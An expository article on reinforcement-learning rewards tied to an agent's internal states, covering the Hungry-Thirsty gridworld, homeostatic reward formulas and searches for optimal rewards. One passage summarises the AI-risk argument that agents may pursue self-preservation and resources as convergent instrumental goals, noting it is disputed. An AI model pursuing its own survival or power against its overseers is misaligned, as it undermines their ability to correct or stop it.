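# Rewards based on an agent's internal states, and the drives they produce

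## Reward, bodily state and the designer's objective

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to favour behaviour that brings more of a numerical signal, called reward. The reward usually depends on events in the outside world, such as scoring a point in a game or dropping a can into a bin, but it can also depend on the agent's own condition. A robot may lose reward while its battery is low, even though its designer cares only about how many cans it collects. Similarly, a simulated animal may lose reward while it is thirsty, even if the designer's only concern is how much it eats.

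Before there were computers that learn, the psychologist Clark Hull held that bodily deficits such as hunger and thirst prompt behaviour, and that relief from them reinforces it. Researchers later built versions of this idea into artificial agents, sometimes to imitate animals and sometimes because the agents performed better that way. However, an agent rewarded for obtaining a means, such as water, may keep seeking it when it no longer serves any end.

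### How reward becomes value

An agent starts in the leftmost cell of a three-cell corridor, with food in the rightmost cell. The agent's *state* is the cell it occupies. Its *actions* are to step left, step right or eat. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, for example "step right until you reach the food, then eat". The reward is 1 for eating and 0 for everything else, and the agent goes back to the start after each meal.

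The agent's task is to maximise its *discounted return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, walking straight to the food earns its single reward on the third step, for a return of 0.9² = 0.81. Dithering for two steps on the way brings the return down to about 0.66. (For simplicity, this counts only one meal.)

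The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there. Under the direct policy the food cell has a value of 1, the middle cell 0.9 and the starting cell 0.81. A new agent knows none of this and has to estimate it. One standard method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s, and corrects it after each step:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

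The reward just received is r, the new state is s′, the maximum is over the actions b available in s′, and α sets how fast the agent learns. Suppose α is 0.5 and all the estimates begin at zero. The first meal raises the estimate for eating to 0.5. On the next trip, the estimate for stepping right from the middle cell rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, although that step has never earned a reward. Value spreads backwards from the food one cell at a time, so a little reaches the starting cell on the trip after that.

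The reward function gives *primary reward* directly, while *learned value*, which psychologists would call secondary or conditioned reward, is what the agent comes to predict. The middle cell of the corridor has learned value but no primary reward.

### Why the body belongs to the environment

An animal's reward signal arises inside the animal, in its dopamine system for instance, after it has perceived or eaten something such as a piece of fruit. Textbook diagrams of reinforcement learning instead show the reward coming to the agent from its environment. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, regard this picture as seriously misleading for anyone who wants to relate reinforcement learning to animals.

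Their remedy is to split the learner's environment in two. The external environment contains the fruit, the ground and the other animals. The internal environment contains the systems inside the animal but outside the part that learns and decides, including the mechanism that computes reward. The "agent" is then only the decision-making part, and the organism is that agent together with its internal environment.

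The boundary between a learner and its environment marks the limit of what the learner controls, so the stomach counts as part of the environment even though it is inside the body. A thirsty learner can decide to drink, but whether its thirst then ends depends on the body. Reward also belongs to the environment, since an agent that could set its own reward to any number would have no task left. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, treats even the muscles as part of the internal environment. Strictly, the learner only makes decisions, and the internal environment turns them into actions.

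The longer paper also uses a distinction from neuroscience. In ordinary speech, a reward is an object or event, such as a drink of water, that makes an animal come back for more, whereas in reinforcement learning it is only the signal. "Water is rewarded" is therefore shorthand for the reward function giving a higher number when the agent drinks or is not thirsty.

The split does not change the mathematics, because thirst becomes one more component of the state, next to location. Under this split, all rewards come from within the agent, so rewards for bodily states are not special in that respect. The value of food to an animal depends on how full it is, and the monkeys that Harry Harlow watched work at mechanical puzzles for hours, with no prospect of food, still needed puzzles in the outside world. Rewards differ in which variables the reward function takes as input, and thirst is one possible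 input.

### Scoring a life and rewarding a step

Singh and colleagues distinguish an agent's reward from its designer's objective, which are easy to confuse because they coincide in the simplest applications. They represent the objective with a fitness function, which gives the agent's entire history a single score. The reward function gives a number at every step, and the agent learns only from those numbers. The discount factor is also part of the agent, so if fitness is the amount of food eaten in a lifetime, a late meal counts as much as an early one, however heavily the agent discounts the future.

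In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) give the usual account of where the reward function comes from, which is that engineers supply it in artificial intelligence and evolution supplies it in animals. They add that theories which derive reward from the body's need to keep its temperature or water near some level still rely on evolution to explain where those levels came from.

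*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues, reports that designers seldom reward only the objective, because a reward that matches it exactly is often sparse, and sparse rewards are hard to learn from. This practice departs from the advice the paper quotes from the field's standard textbook, that reward should convey what the agent is to achieve but not how. Similarly, an animal rewarded only when its offspring were born would have a reward that closely matched its fitness but gave it almost no guidance from day to day.

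### The Hungry-Thirsty world

A simulated world built by Singh and colleagues illustrates the difference between objective and reward. It is a six-by-six grid, divided into four rooms by barriers with gaps in them. Food is in one randomly chosen corner and water in another, and both stay there for the agent's lifetime of 75,000 steps. The agent can move in four directions, though moves sometimes fail. It can also eat, which works only at the food, and drink, which works only at the water.

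Eating removes hunger for one step. After the agent drinks, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each later step, so a drink lasts ten steps on average. If the agent tries to eat while thirsty, the action fails.

Fitness goes up by one for every step on which the agent is fed. Water adds nothing to it.

Under these rules, an agent that has just drunk will often be thirsty again before it can reach food. Two corners on the same side of the grid are five moves apart, and opposite corners are ten, not counting detours around the barriers. If the agent drinks and sets off at once, the probability that it is still free of thirst is 0.9⁵, or 59%, after five moves and 35% after ten. Food and water lie in opposite corners in a third of worlds, and in those worlds the agent will get thirsty before it eats on most trips from the water, even if no move fails.

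The agent observes its two coordinates and whether it is hungry and thirsty. The reward functions that Singh and colleagues considered ignore location and depend only on the two bodily facts, which leaves four possible conditions. Booth and colleagues write such a reward function as four numbers in a row:

[hungry and thirsty, hungry and not thirsty, fed and thirsty, fed and not thirsty]

Although a thirsty agent cannot eat, the third condition arises when thirst returns on the same step that the agent eats.

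In this notation the bare objective is [0, 0, 1, 1], which rewards the agent for being fed, whether or not it is thirsty. The best reward that Singh and colleagues found by search was [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5]. Under that function, a hungry agent always receives a small penalty, which is larger if it is also thirsty. The difference between the first two numbers matters most because the agent is hungry nearly all the time. When the second number is higher than the first, the reward function itself favours relief from thirst.

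Booth and colleagues use a modified version of the world, with four-by-four as well as six-by-six grids and episodes of 200 steps instead of one long life. The rules about eating and thirst are the same, but scores from the two versions are not comparable.

### Three places for a drive for water

In theories descended from Hull's, a drive is a quantity that grows as the body moves away from a desired condition. People also use the word loosely for any lasting tendency to seek something. In this loose sense, an agent in the Hungry-Thirsty world can have a drive for water in different ways that look alike to a casual observer.

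The reward function can encode the value of not being thirsty, so the agent does not have to discover it. With the rewards [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5], an agent that is hungry, as it nearly always is, receives more reward when it is not also thirsty. This holds from the first step of its life, wherever the water is. The agent still has to learn where the water is and how to get there.

The drive to drink can also come from learned value. Consider an agent with the bare objective, [0, 0, 1, 1], standing at the water just after a drink, with the food five moves away. Let γ be 0.99, as in the original experiments, and suppose that moves never fail. At each step the agent stays free of thirst with probability 0.9, so each step of delay multiplies the value of reaching the food without thirst by 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. Arriving without thirst and eating until thirst returns is worth 1/(1 − 0.891), or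 about 9.2. At the water, this is worth about 0.891⁵ × 9.2, or 5.2, counting only a single trip. A thirsty agent that stays at the food forever gets zero reward. An agent that has learned these values accurately will therefore leave the food to drink, even though drinking itself gives no reward.

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) show learned value of this sort in a much larger world. They trained an agent in Crafter, a two-dimensional simplification of the video game Minecraft. The agent has levels of food, water and energy, and its health declines when any of them runs out. The reward function gives 1 for each of 22 achievements the first time the agent completes it. It also gives 0.1 for each point of health gained and subtracts 0.1 for each point lost. It does not depend directly on the water level.

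To find out what the agent had learned about water, the researchers edited saved moments of play and compared the value that the network predicted with and without water in the surroundings. They treated the difference as the premium on water, and measured it at different levels of the agent's health and internal water. If the network had learned what water is for, the premium should be positive, and larger for an agent with 2 points of health and no water inside than for one with full health, a full water level or both. That ordering held in 82.25% of cases, and the equivalent ordering for food in 83.24%. An agent that simply valued the sight of water would not pass this test, because its premium would not depend on need. However, the test failed in more than one case in six, and it measures the network's predictions rather than the agent's subsequent actions.

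Finally, a drive for water may exist only in an agent's behaviour. A programmer could write the rule "if thirsty, go to the water", which involves no learning. An evolutionary method could breed controllers and keep those that eat most, without any controller estimating the value of a state. The survivors would drink when thirsty, but they need not represent water as good. An observer who spoke of their drive for water would be describing a pattern in their movements.

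An observer can therefore learn very little about an agent's reward function by watching it drink. Singh and colleagues show the policy of one trained agent, which walks back and forth between food and water. But Booth and colleagues point out that the best policy under the bare objective also does this, going to the water to drink when thirsty and to the food to eat otherwise. They add that learning algorithms can often find this policy from the bare objective, although many learn faster when the reward also favours being free of thirst.

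An agent that learns well enough will drink without any reward for water, but whether a given agent does so depends on how it learns and how long it has. Under [0, 0, 1, 1], a new agent receives nothing until it has found the water by chance, drunk, reached the food before thirst returned and eaten. Only then can the value it learns for eating begin to spread, slowly, back to the earlier steps, including drinking. In the original experiments, rewards that were positive for being fed and zero otherwise did very badly over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. The same problem affects software that designs rewards. *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) finds that most existing methods of this kind depend on actions that the objective already rewards, such as eating, and struggle with actions like drinking.

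### Instrumental drives and convergent goals

When a designer, or evolution, builds a lasting preference for water into the reward function because water helps the agent eat, the result is an *instrumental drive*. The drive is instrumental from the designer's point of view, but the agent's learning algorithm treats reward for relief from thirst as primary reward and has no record of why it was included.

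The phrase is easily confused with an idea from the debate about risks from advanced AI. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) describes a *convergent instrumental goal* as something "useful for a wide range of final goals". The usual example is staying alive, and another is having resources. Whatever an agent ultimately wants, it will probably get less of it if it is destroyed or has nothing to work with. The terminology adds to the confusion because, as *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) notes, Stephen Omohundro, an early writer on the subject, called self-protection a "drive", while the philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke of convergent instrumental values.

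One could apply Tarsney's convergence test to drinking. Informally, Tarsney asks whether most final goals, drawn at random with no favouritism among outcomes, would make it rational to pursue a given thing. Suppose we draw the four numbers of a Hungry-Thirsty reward at random. In half of all draws the second number is higher than the first, and an agent can then gain reward by staying at the water and drinking. In some of the remaining draws, the reward for being fed is high enough to make drinking worthwhile anyway. Drinking is therefore worthwhile under more than half of the possible rewards, and on this loose reading it is something like a convergent goal in that environment.

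That still does not make it an instrumental drive in any particular agent. An agent with the bare objective goes to the water because water leads to food. If the food disappeared for good and the agent kept learning, its estimates of the value of water would decline towards zero. An agent with the rewards [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5] would still lose less by drinking than by not drinking.

Researchers dispute how much convergence can establish. Tarsney himself concludes that the claim about power contains some truth but may be of limited use for prediction, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading arguments fail to show that AI systems would pursue their goals to the point of catastrophe. Instrumental drives do not depend on the outcome of this dispute. Anyone who has the four numbers that define a reward function can check whether it rewards water.

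## Writing a reward from bodily needs

A designer choosing the numbers in a reward function can start from the body's needs. Hull explained reward in terms of these needs in *Principles of Behavior* (1943). In his view, a food pellet is rewarding to a hungry rat because it reduces a drive.

Hull's theory dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, then lost ground. *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2011) lists three difficulties for theories of this kind. First, animals eat and drink even when they have no detectable deficit. Second, food that goes straight into a vein, or in some cases the stomach, removes the deficit without acting as a reward. Rats quickly learned to run down an alley for milk they could drink, but not for milk piped into their stomachs. Third, the theories assumed that an animal with a deficit knows what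 to do about it.

Reinforcement learning can handle the last difficulty, because an algorithm such as Q-learning will learn by itself how to reach water once relief from thirst is rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin therefore wrote Hull's idea as a reward function that any such algorithm can use. The approach is now called homeostatically regulated reinforcement learning.

### Drive as a distance

The body has some number of internal variables, such as water, glucose and temperature, and each has a setpoint. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define the drive as a distance from the setpoints:

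D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the present level of the first variable, h₁* is its setpoint, and n and m are constants that the modeller chooses. The reward for a step is the fall in drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

If water is the only variable, its setpoint is 10, and n and m are equal, then the drive is just the distance from 10. An agent at 7 has a drive of 3. A drink that brings it to 9 earns a reward of 2. A drink of six units takes it to 13, which is as far from the setpoint as 7, so it earns nothing, and any larger drink earns a negative reward. Some earlier models instead calculated the reward by multiplying the deficit by the size of the drink. In those models, a bigger drink always earns a thirsty agent more, even if it overshoots the setpoint.

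The exponents determine how the reward for reducing a deficit depends on its size. If n is 4 and m is 2, the drive for a single need is the square of the deficit. Reducing the deficit from 3 to 2 then gives a reward of 9 − 4 = 5, while reducing it from 1 to 0 gives a reward of only 1. This agrees with experiments in which a rat must work harder for each successive pellet, and hungrier rats work longer before giving up. The same curvature makes the agent averse to risk. A certain deficit of 2 has a drive of 4, whereas an even chance of 0 or 4 has an average drive of 8.

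The exponents also make needs interact. If n and m are both 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance, so an agent with a thirst deficit of 3 and a hunger deficit of 4 has a drive of 5. Drinking until its thirst is gone lowers the drive to 4, which gives a reward of 1. The same drink would have given a reward of 3 if the agent had not been hungry. Keramati and Gutkin count this as a success, because in animals a strong need tends to suppress the pursuit of others. For example, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and thirst interferes with working for food.

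It is less clear that a designer should want this. In the Hungry-Thirsty world, drinking is a means to eating, so a drink benefits the agent most when it is hungry. But if hunger and thirst each count as a deficit of 1, the straight-line drive gives a reward of 0.41 for relieving thirst when the agent is hungry and 1 when it is fed. Learned value could make up the difference, but the reward was added to supply what the agent is slow to learn.

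Readers who copy the formulas may also want to check the printed conditions. The 2014 paper gives n > m > 1, which produces the effects described here. The 2011 paper gives m > n > 2 for the same formula, which would make small deficits weigh more than large ones. In the 2014 paper, the inequality for the interaction between needs has the wrong sign, although the surrounding text correctly calls the effect inhibitory.

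### Why the reward amounts to regulation

An agent that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close to the setpoints as it can. Write D for the drive now and D′ for the drive one step later. The reward splits into two parts:

D − D′ = (D − γD′) − (1 − γ)D′

The first part is a case of potential-based shaping, a kind of added reward that leaves the best behaviour unchanged. In this case the reason is easy to see. Over a lifetime, the first parts add up to

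(D₀ − γD₁) + γ(D₁ − γD₂) + γ²(D₂ − γD₃) + …

Each drive after D₀ appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Everything cancels except D₀, the drive at the start, and the agent can do nothing about that. (If life ends after T steps, a term γᵀD_T is left over, which shrinks towards zero as T grows, provided the drive has an upper limit.) Only the second parts depend on behaviour, so

return = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

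The agent gets the highest return by making the discounted sum of its future drives as small as possible.

Keramati and Gutkin reach the same equation by writing out the discounted rewards and collecting the terms for each drive. Their proof covers only paths that end after a finite number of steps at the setpoint, where the drive is zero. The cancellation above does not need that restriction. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) proves a version for continuous time, in which the reward is minus the rate at which the drive changes. In that version, the factor −(1 − γ) becomes the natural logarithm of γ, which is also negative. For γ = 0.9, the factors are −0.1 and about −0.105.

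Consider three ways for an agent to get from a water level of 7 back to the setpoint of 10, with the drive as plain distance:

| Water level at each step | Discounted sum of later drives, γ = 0.9 | Return, γ = 0.9 | Return without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 10, 10 | 0 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 7, 7, 10 | 3 | 2.7 | 3 |
| 7, 4, 10 | 6 | 2.4 | 3 |

With discounting, the agent gets the highest return by drinking at once, a lower one by waiting, and the lowest by getting thirstier first. Without discounting, all three returns are the same, because the rewards add up to the first drive minus the last. The agent then has no reason to avoid a dangerous detour, provided it gets back. With γ at 0.99, the returns would be 3, 2.97 and 2.94, so an agent that looks far ahead has only small differences between returns to learn from.

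Keramati and Gutkin took this as a reason why animals discount the future at all, but the referees, whose comments eLife published with the replies, were not convinced. One referee pointed out that an animal whose body temperature reaches 45°C never gets back to 37°C. On this view, discounting solves a problem that arises only because the calculation lets the animal reach 45°C and recover. Another referee noted that the link between reward and stability follows from how the theory defines drive, so the proof holds only inside the theory. Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the claim that theirs was the only explanation of discounting.

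They also ran a simulation to show that agents can learn to avoid deadly states without visiting them. The agent starts 30 units from the setpoint with no prior knowledge and can move its internal state up or down one unit at a time. A long run of steps in the same direction is unlikely, and each step away from the setpoint brings a punishment that makes another such step less likely. One agent, run for a million trials, never strayed more than 40 units from the setpoint. Among 100,000 agents that ran for 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61. This is only partly reassuring, since no state in the simulation is lethal. If the limit of survival had been 45 units from the setpoint, at least one agent would have died while learning.

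The second referee's point matters more to a designer. The equation guarantees that the best behaviour under this reward regulates whatever variables the drive measures, but not that regulating them serves any other purpose.

### The cost that is easy to leave out

The cancellation works only if the agent is penalized for getting thirsty as well as rewarded for drinking. With a setpoint of 10 and a drive equal to the distance from it, falling to 7 gives a reward of −3 and drinking back to 10 gives +3. If the fall takes one step and the drink the next, then at γ = 0.9 the cycle has a discounted return of −3 + 2.7 = −0.3, so the agent does better by staying at 10.

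Suppose the designer rewards each drink by how much it reduces the drive, but forgets to penalize the fall in water level that precedes it. Each cycle of getting thirsty and drinking now earns a reward of 3 (slightly less with discounting), while an agent that never gets thirsty earns nothing. The agent therefore has a reason to let its water run down, and to exert itself if that makes it thirsty sooner.

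This mistake is easy to make when starting from the original theory, in which reward comes from the outcome of an action, such as a drink, and the body doesn't change between outcomes. Laurencon and colleagues criticise this feature because an agent whose body never changes by itself can reach the setpoint once and then do nothing for ever. Making the body lose water over time fixes that problem, but a designer who still computes the reward only when the agent drinks leaves out the penalty for getting thirstier. Computing D − D′ on every step, whatever the agent did, includes it.

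Larger exponents make the mistake worse. If the body loses one unit of water per step and the drive is the square of the deficit, an agent that drinks after each lost unit earns 1 each time, or 3 for every three units. An agent that waits until it has lost three units earns 9 for drinking the same amount of water. The agent therefore gains by delaying the drink, even if it cannot speed up its thirst.

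Keramati and Gutkin built a related fault into their model to study overeating. They added a fixed bonus, T, to the reward for each portion of an especially tasty food. Simulated agents that started 50 units below the setpoint ate ordinary food until they reached it. With the tasty food, which was equally nutritious, they ate more and settled above the setpoint.

If the drive is a squared distance, the bonus T has the same effect as raising the setpoint by T/2K, where K is the size of a portion. With a setpoint of 10, portions of 1 and a bonus of 4, the agent behaves as though its setpoint were 12. It still stops, because each portion above the setpoint reduces the reward by more than the one before. If the drive is plain distance, every portion above the setpoint reduces the reward by only 1, so a bonus of 4 gives the agent no reason to stop eating. A designer who adds a small bonus for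 drinking may therefore cause mild or unlimited excess, depending on an exponent chosen for other reasons.

### What the agent has to sense

A drink of three units gives a reward of 3 to an agent whose water level is 7 and a reward of −3 to one whose level is 10. If the agent cannot sense its water level, the same action in the same place seems to give a different reward each time. Keramati and Gutkin (2011) solve this by having the agent learn over internal and external states together. The Hungry-Thirsty agent already does this, with 36 cells and four bodily conditions making 144 states. If hunger and thirst each had 11 levels, there would be 4,356 states. With many internal variables, a table of values soon becomes too large to fill, so Keramati and Gutkin suggest a function approximator, such as a neural network, that exploits the structure of the problem.

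More recent agents usually have these senses built in. Laurencon and colleagues' agent senses how far each variable is from its setpoint, but not the level or the setpoint itself. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), the reward is proportional to the fall in drive, and the agent observes its own internal state as well as its surroundings. In one condition it also observes a partner's internal state. Yoshida (2025) points out that an agent that senses its body over time implicitly has information about its latest reward, since the reward is a function of those sensations.

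The designer must also choose what the reward mechanism senses. Water takes time to reach the tissues, so a reward triggered by a rise in the body's water level comes late. Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals use taste and other sensations in the mouth to estimate how a drink will affect the body, and that the reward depends on this estimate. That would explain why food infused into a vein, which the animal can't taste, is not rewarding.

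The idea was tested against an experiment from 1969 in which thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key began to deliver water, by mouth for one group and directly into the stomach for the other. The first group switched to the yellow key and pecked it less as their thirst went away. The second group never switched, although the yellow key would have relieved their thirst just as well. Simulated agents behaved the same way when their reward depended on the estimate and their internal state depended on the water actually received.

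An estimate makes the reward immediate, but it can be wrong. Saccharin, for example, tastes like food but contains no calories. Maximising reward is equivalent to regulating the body only while the estimates are right on average. Rewarding an artificial agent for drinking, instead of for the resulting water level, carries the same risk.

### Eating and exploring without need

Animals often eat before they are hungry, and Hull's critics took this as evidence against his theory. Drive reduction can explain this behaviour if the agent learns to predict, because the agent minimises the sum of its drives over time and may accept a deviation now to avoid a larger one later.

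Suppose an agent at its setpoint of 10 is warned that it will lose four units of water on the next step, after which it can drink back to 10. If it does nothing, it will be four units below the setpoint for one step. If it drinks two extra units first, it will be two units above the setpoint and then two below. When the drive is the squared distance from the setpoint and γ is 0.9, the discounted drives total 14.4 for doing nothing and 7.6 for drinking early, so drinking early is better. With plain distance the totals are 3.6 and 3.8, so drinking early is slightly worse. Whether an agent prepares for an expected loss can therefore depend on the exponents too.

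Keramati and Gutkin apply this reasoning to rats that received ethanol every day, always after the same cue. The ethanol lowered their body temperature markedly on the first day, but this effect faded over eight days. When the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol on the ninth day, the rats' temperature rose above normal, which suggests that they had learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated agent could respond to the cue by either warming itself or doing nothing. It learned to warm itself because this kept its temperature closer to the setpoint over the following day.

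*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) extends the argument to needs that depend on each other. A fever, for example, temporarily moves body temperature away from its setpoint, but helps clear an infection that would otherwise disturb the body for longer. An observer who looked only at temperature would think regulation had failed.

Exploration is harder to derive from bodily needs. An agent may explore because it has learned that exploring tends to turn up food, but that does not obviously explain an animal's interest in a puzzle for its own sake. Keramati and Gutkin say that their theory applies only to rewards backed by a regulatory system, and leave novelty and social contact as open problems. Yoshida and colleagues suggest adding a separate reward for novelty to the homeostatic reward. This could well help an agent find water, but it also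 changes the problem. A novelty reward does not generally cancel out over time, so the behaviour with the highest total reward may no longer be the best regulation.

### Agents trained this way

*Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated agent in a square enclosure with two resources at fixed places. The setpoint is 1 for the first resource and 2 for the second. The agent starts with little of either, and its levels of both drift if it does nothing. It can walk, run, go to a resource, consume it, or sleep. Walking tires its muscles, and past certain thresholds of fatigue it can no longer run, or walk, or do anything except sleep. Fatigue limits what the agent can do but is not part of the drive.

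The agent starts with its drive function but has to learn how its body and surroundings respond to its actions. One neural network learns to predict these responses, and a second learns to estimate the discounted future drive. At each step, the agent usually takes the best action according to the two networks, but sometimes takes a random one. About 30% of its actions over each run were exploratory.

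The researchers ran the simulation for 6,000, 8,000, 10,000 and 14,000 iterations. Early on, the agent's stores fell below zero. After about 3,000 iterations, neither store fell below 1, which is the setpoint for the first resource but half the setpoint for the second. By 8,000 iterations the second store was also approaching its setpoint, and by 14,000 the agent had settled into travelling directly between the two places.

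The experiment shows that an agent can learn to regulate two needs from this reward without knowing at first where the resources are. The paper calls it a proof of concept. The agent's stores fell below zero, which a real animal would not have survived, and the researchers did not train a second agent on a different reward for comparison.

Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, used deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, to train agents to control their own movements in detail. Of the homeostatic rewards they compared, the one based on the difference in drive performed best. A reward of −(1 − γ)D′ on each step has the same best behaviour, by the equation above, so if the difference does better in practice, it is probably because it is easier to learn from. Laurencon and colleagues also report,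 from work by Yoshida's group, that simply rewarding an agent for capturing food did not produce homeostatic behaviour, as expected, since such a reward gives the agent no reason to stop when it is full.

The agents have become more elaborate over time. Yoshida (2018) describes agents that used a single internal reward to learn to eat food, avoid poison and keep their essential variables stable, in some cases with visual input. *Reinforcement learning and neural architecture for behavioural homeostasis* (Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi, 2023) describes earlier work as limited to small-scale problems and aims to extend it to richer senses and continuous movement. The 2025 review by Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin lists agents that combine images with other senses and at least one system that works on a physical robot. It also describes an agent by Dulberg and colleagues that has a separate learner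 for each need, with the learners competing to choose the next action. The review reports that this design seems to help in complex environments.

### Which needs, and how much each should count

All these agents are meant to regulate their internal states. The designer of the Hungry-Thirsty agent, however, wants it to eat, and a homeostatic reward can fail badly at getting it to do so.

Suppose the designer gives the agent one point of drive for being hungry and one for being thirsty. By the equation above, rewarding the fall in drive leads to the same best behaviour as penalising the agent for its drive at each step, which is [−2, −1, −1, 0] in the four-number notation. Suppose also that food and water are in opposite corners, ten moves apart, and ignore the barriers and failed moves. An agent that stays at the water and drinks whenever thirst returns is always hungry but is thirsty only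 one step in eleven, so its average drive is 1.09. An agent that sets out for the food, eats if it arrives before getting thirsty, and turns back as soon as it is thirsty spends about 43% of its life thirsty and 20% fed, so its average drive is 1.23. The first agent regulates its drive better, but it never eats and its fitness is zero.

When the corners are only five moves apart, travelling is better, at 0.95 against 1.09. The straight-line drive rewards relief from thirst less when the agent is hungry. With this drive, travelling is better even over ten moves, but only narrowly, at 0.99 against 1.04. If the barriers add two moves to the trip, staying at the water is better again.

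If hunger is counted twice, the average drive over ten moves is 2.09 for staying and 2.03 for travelling, which is enough to correct the simple version. Laurencon and colleagues mention an earlier agent by George Konidaris and Andrew Barto that had adjustable weights like this, which gave priority to needs whose resources were hard to reach. They left such weights out of their own agent, partly to keep the theory simple and partly because an agent that explores can learn which resources are scarce. Leaving them out is reasonable if the goal is balanced regulation, but it does not help the designer of the Hungry-Thirsty agent, who wants the agent fed and cares about thirst only as a means to that. In the best reward that Singh and colleagues found, relief from thirst is worth 0.04 per step to a hungry agent, while being fed is worth at least 0.5 more than being hungry.

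The setpoints raise the same difficulty. Some physiologists doubt that the body has setpoints, and think its variables merely settle where opposing processes balance. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the two descriptions are mathematically interchangeable, because one can always write a drive function whose lowest point is where the system settles. This may answer the physiologists' objection, but a designer still needs another way to decide where the lowest point should be.

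For animals, Keramati and Gutkin suggest treating the setpoints and exponents as free parameters of an evolutionary process. They also concede that survival may be only a means to reproduction, and that a parent will sometimes sacrifice its own stability for its young. If so, the drives for food and water are instrumental, and the strength of each depends on how much it contributed to leaving offspring in the environments where the species evolved. A designer who writes the reward by hand has to choose those strengths without an evolutionary history to set them.

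## Searching for the reward that serves the objective best

A designer who can simulate an agent can search for a reward function instead of working out by hand how much thirst should count. The designer runs agents under many different reward functions, scores each agent's life by the objective, and keeps the reward function whose agents score highest. Singh and colleagues proposed this search as a counterpart to the evolutionary process that gave animals their drives, and first tried it on the Hungry-Thirsty world.

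### The optimal reward problem

Singh and colleagues start from an agent A, which includes its learning algorithm, its senses, and settings such as the discount factor. They add a set R of candidate reward functions, a probability distribution over the environments in which the agent should do well, and a fitness function F.

Placing the agent in an environment M with a reward function r produces a history h, the full record of what the agent observed and did. Chance affects this history, because moves can fail and the agent sometimes acts at random. F(h) is the score of the whole history. The optimal reward function is

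r* = arg max E_M [ E_h [ F(h) ] ], over all r in R

"arg max" means the r that makes the expression as large as possible. The inner average, E_h, is over the histories that the agent could produce in one environment. The outer average, E_M, is over the environments, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that in two equally likely environments, r₁ leads to 6,000 and 2,000 meals, while r₂ leads to 5,000 and 4,000. Then r₂ is better, because it averages 4,500 meals and r₁ averages 4,000.

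The reward function does not appear inside F and affects the score only by changing what the agent learns to do, so it is a setting of the agent, like the learning rate. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) takes this view from the designer's side and adds that a distribution over environments is equivalent to a single environment that begins with a random draw. For example, there are 12 ways to put food and water in different corners of the Hungry-Thirsty grid. A designer who has to serve all 12 worlds has the same problem as one who is building a single agent without knowing which of the 12 it will face.

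If R contains the bare objective, the optimal reward function achieves average fitness at least as high as the objective does, because it is the highest-scoring member of R. It may still do worse in some of the environments. The guarantee also applies only to the true optimum, whereas a search that relies on simulation has to estimate each score. Nor does the guarantee account for the computing power used in the search. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, point out that the designer might have done better to spend that computing power on the agent itself, although this matters less if many agents use the result.

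The best reward function can change with any part of the setup, including the length of the agent's life. Sorg demonstrates this in a grid world where an agent can eat worms, which are worth 0.04 each to the designer, or carry a worm to another corner and eat a fish there, which is worth 1. Fishing takes much longer to learn. Sorg searched for the best reward function separately for lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. Agents with the best reward function got almost all their score from worms in lifetimes of up to 25,000 steps, and almost all from fish in lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, because they then had time to learn to fish and benefit from it.

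### One search inside another

To score one candidate reward function for the Hungry-Thirsty world, the procedure of Singh and colleagues goes through these steps:

1. Choose a learning rate α and an exploration rate ε, which is the probability that the agent acts at random on any given step.
2. Draw a world, and start a new Q-learning agent whose estimates are random numbers between −0.001 and 0.001.
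3. Let the agent live for 75,000 steps, learning from the candidate reward.
4. Count the steps on which it is fed.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 in other worlds, and average the counts.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 with other values of α and ε, and keep the highest average.

The procedure then moves on to the next candidate. Within each life, the agent searches for good behaviour in one world using only the reward, while the outer search compares reward functions using only fitness. Nothing an agent learns passes to the next agent, which starts with estimates close to zero. As Bratman and colleagues explain, the search for behaviour has to be nested inside the search for a reward, because a policy is only good or bad relative to some reward function.

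Step 6 gives each candidate the learning settings that suit it best, so the ranking applies to a designer who can tune those settings together with the reward. The winner's score is likely to be a little too high, because the highest of many noisy averages is usually partly due to luck.

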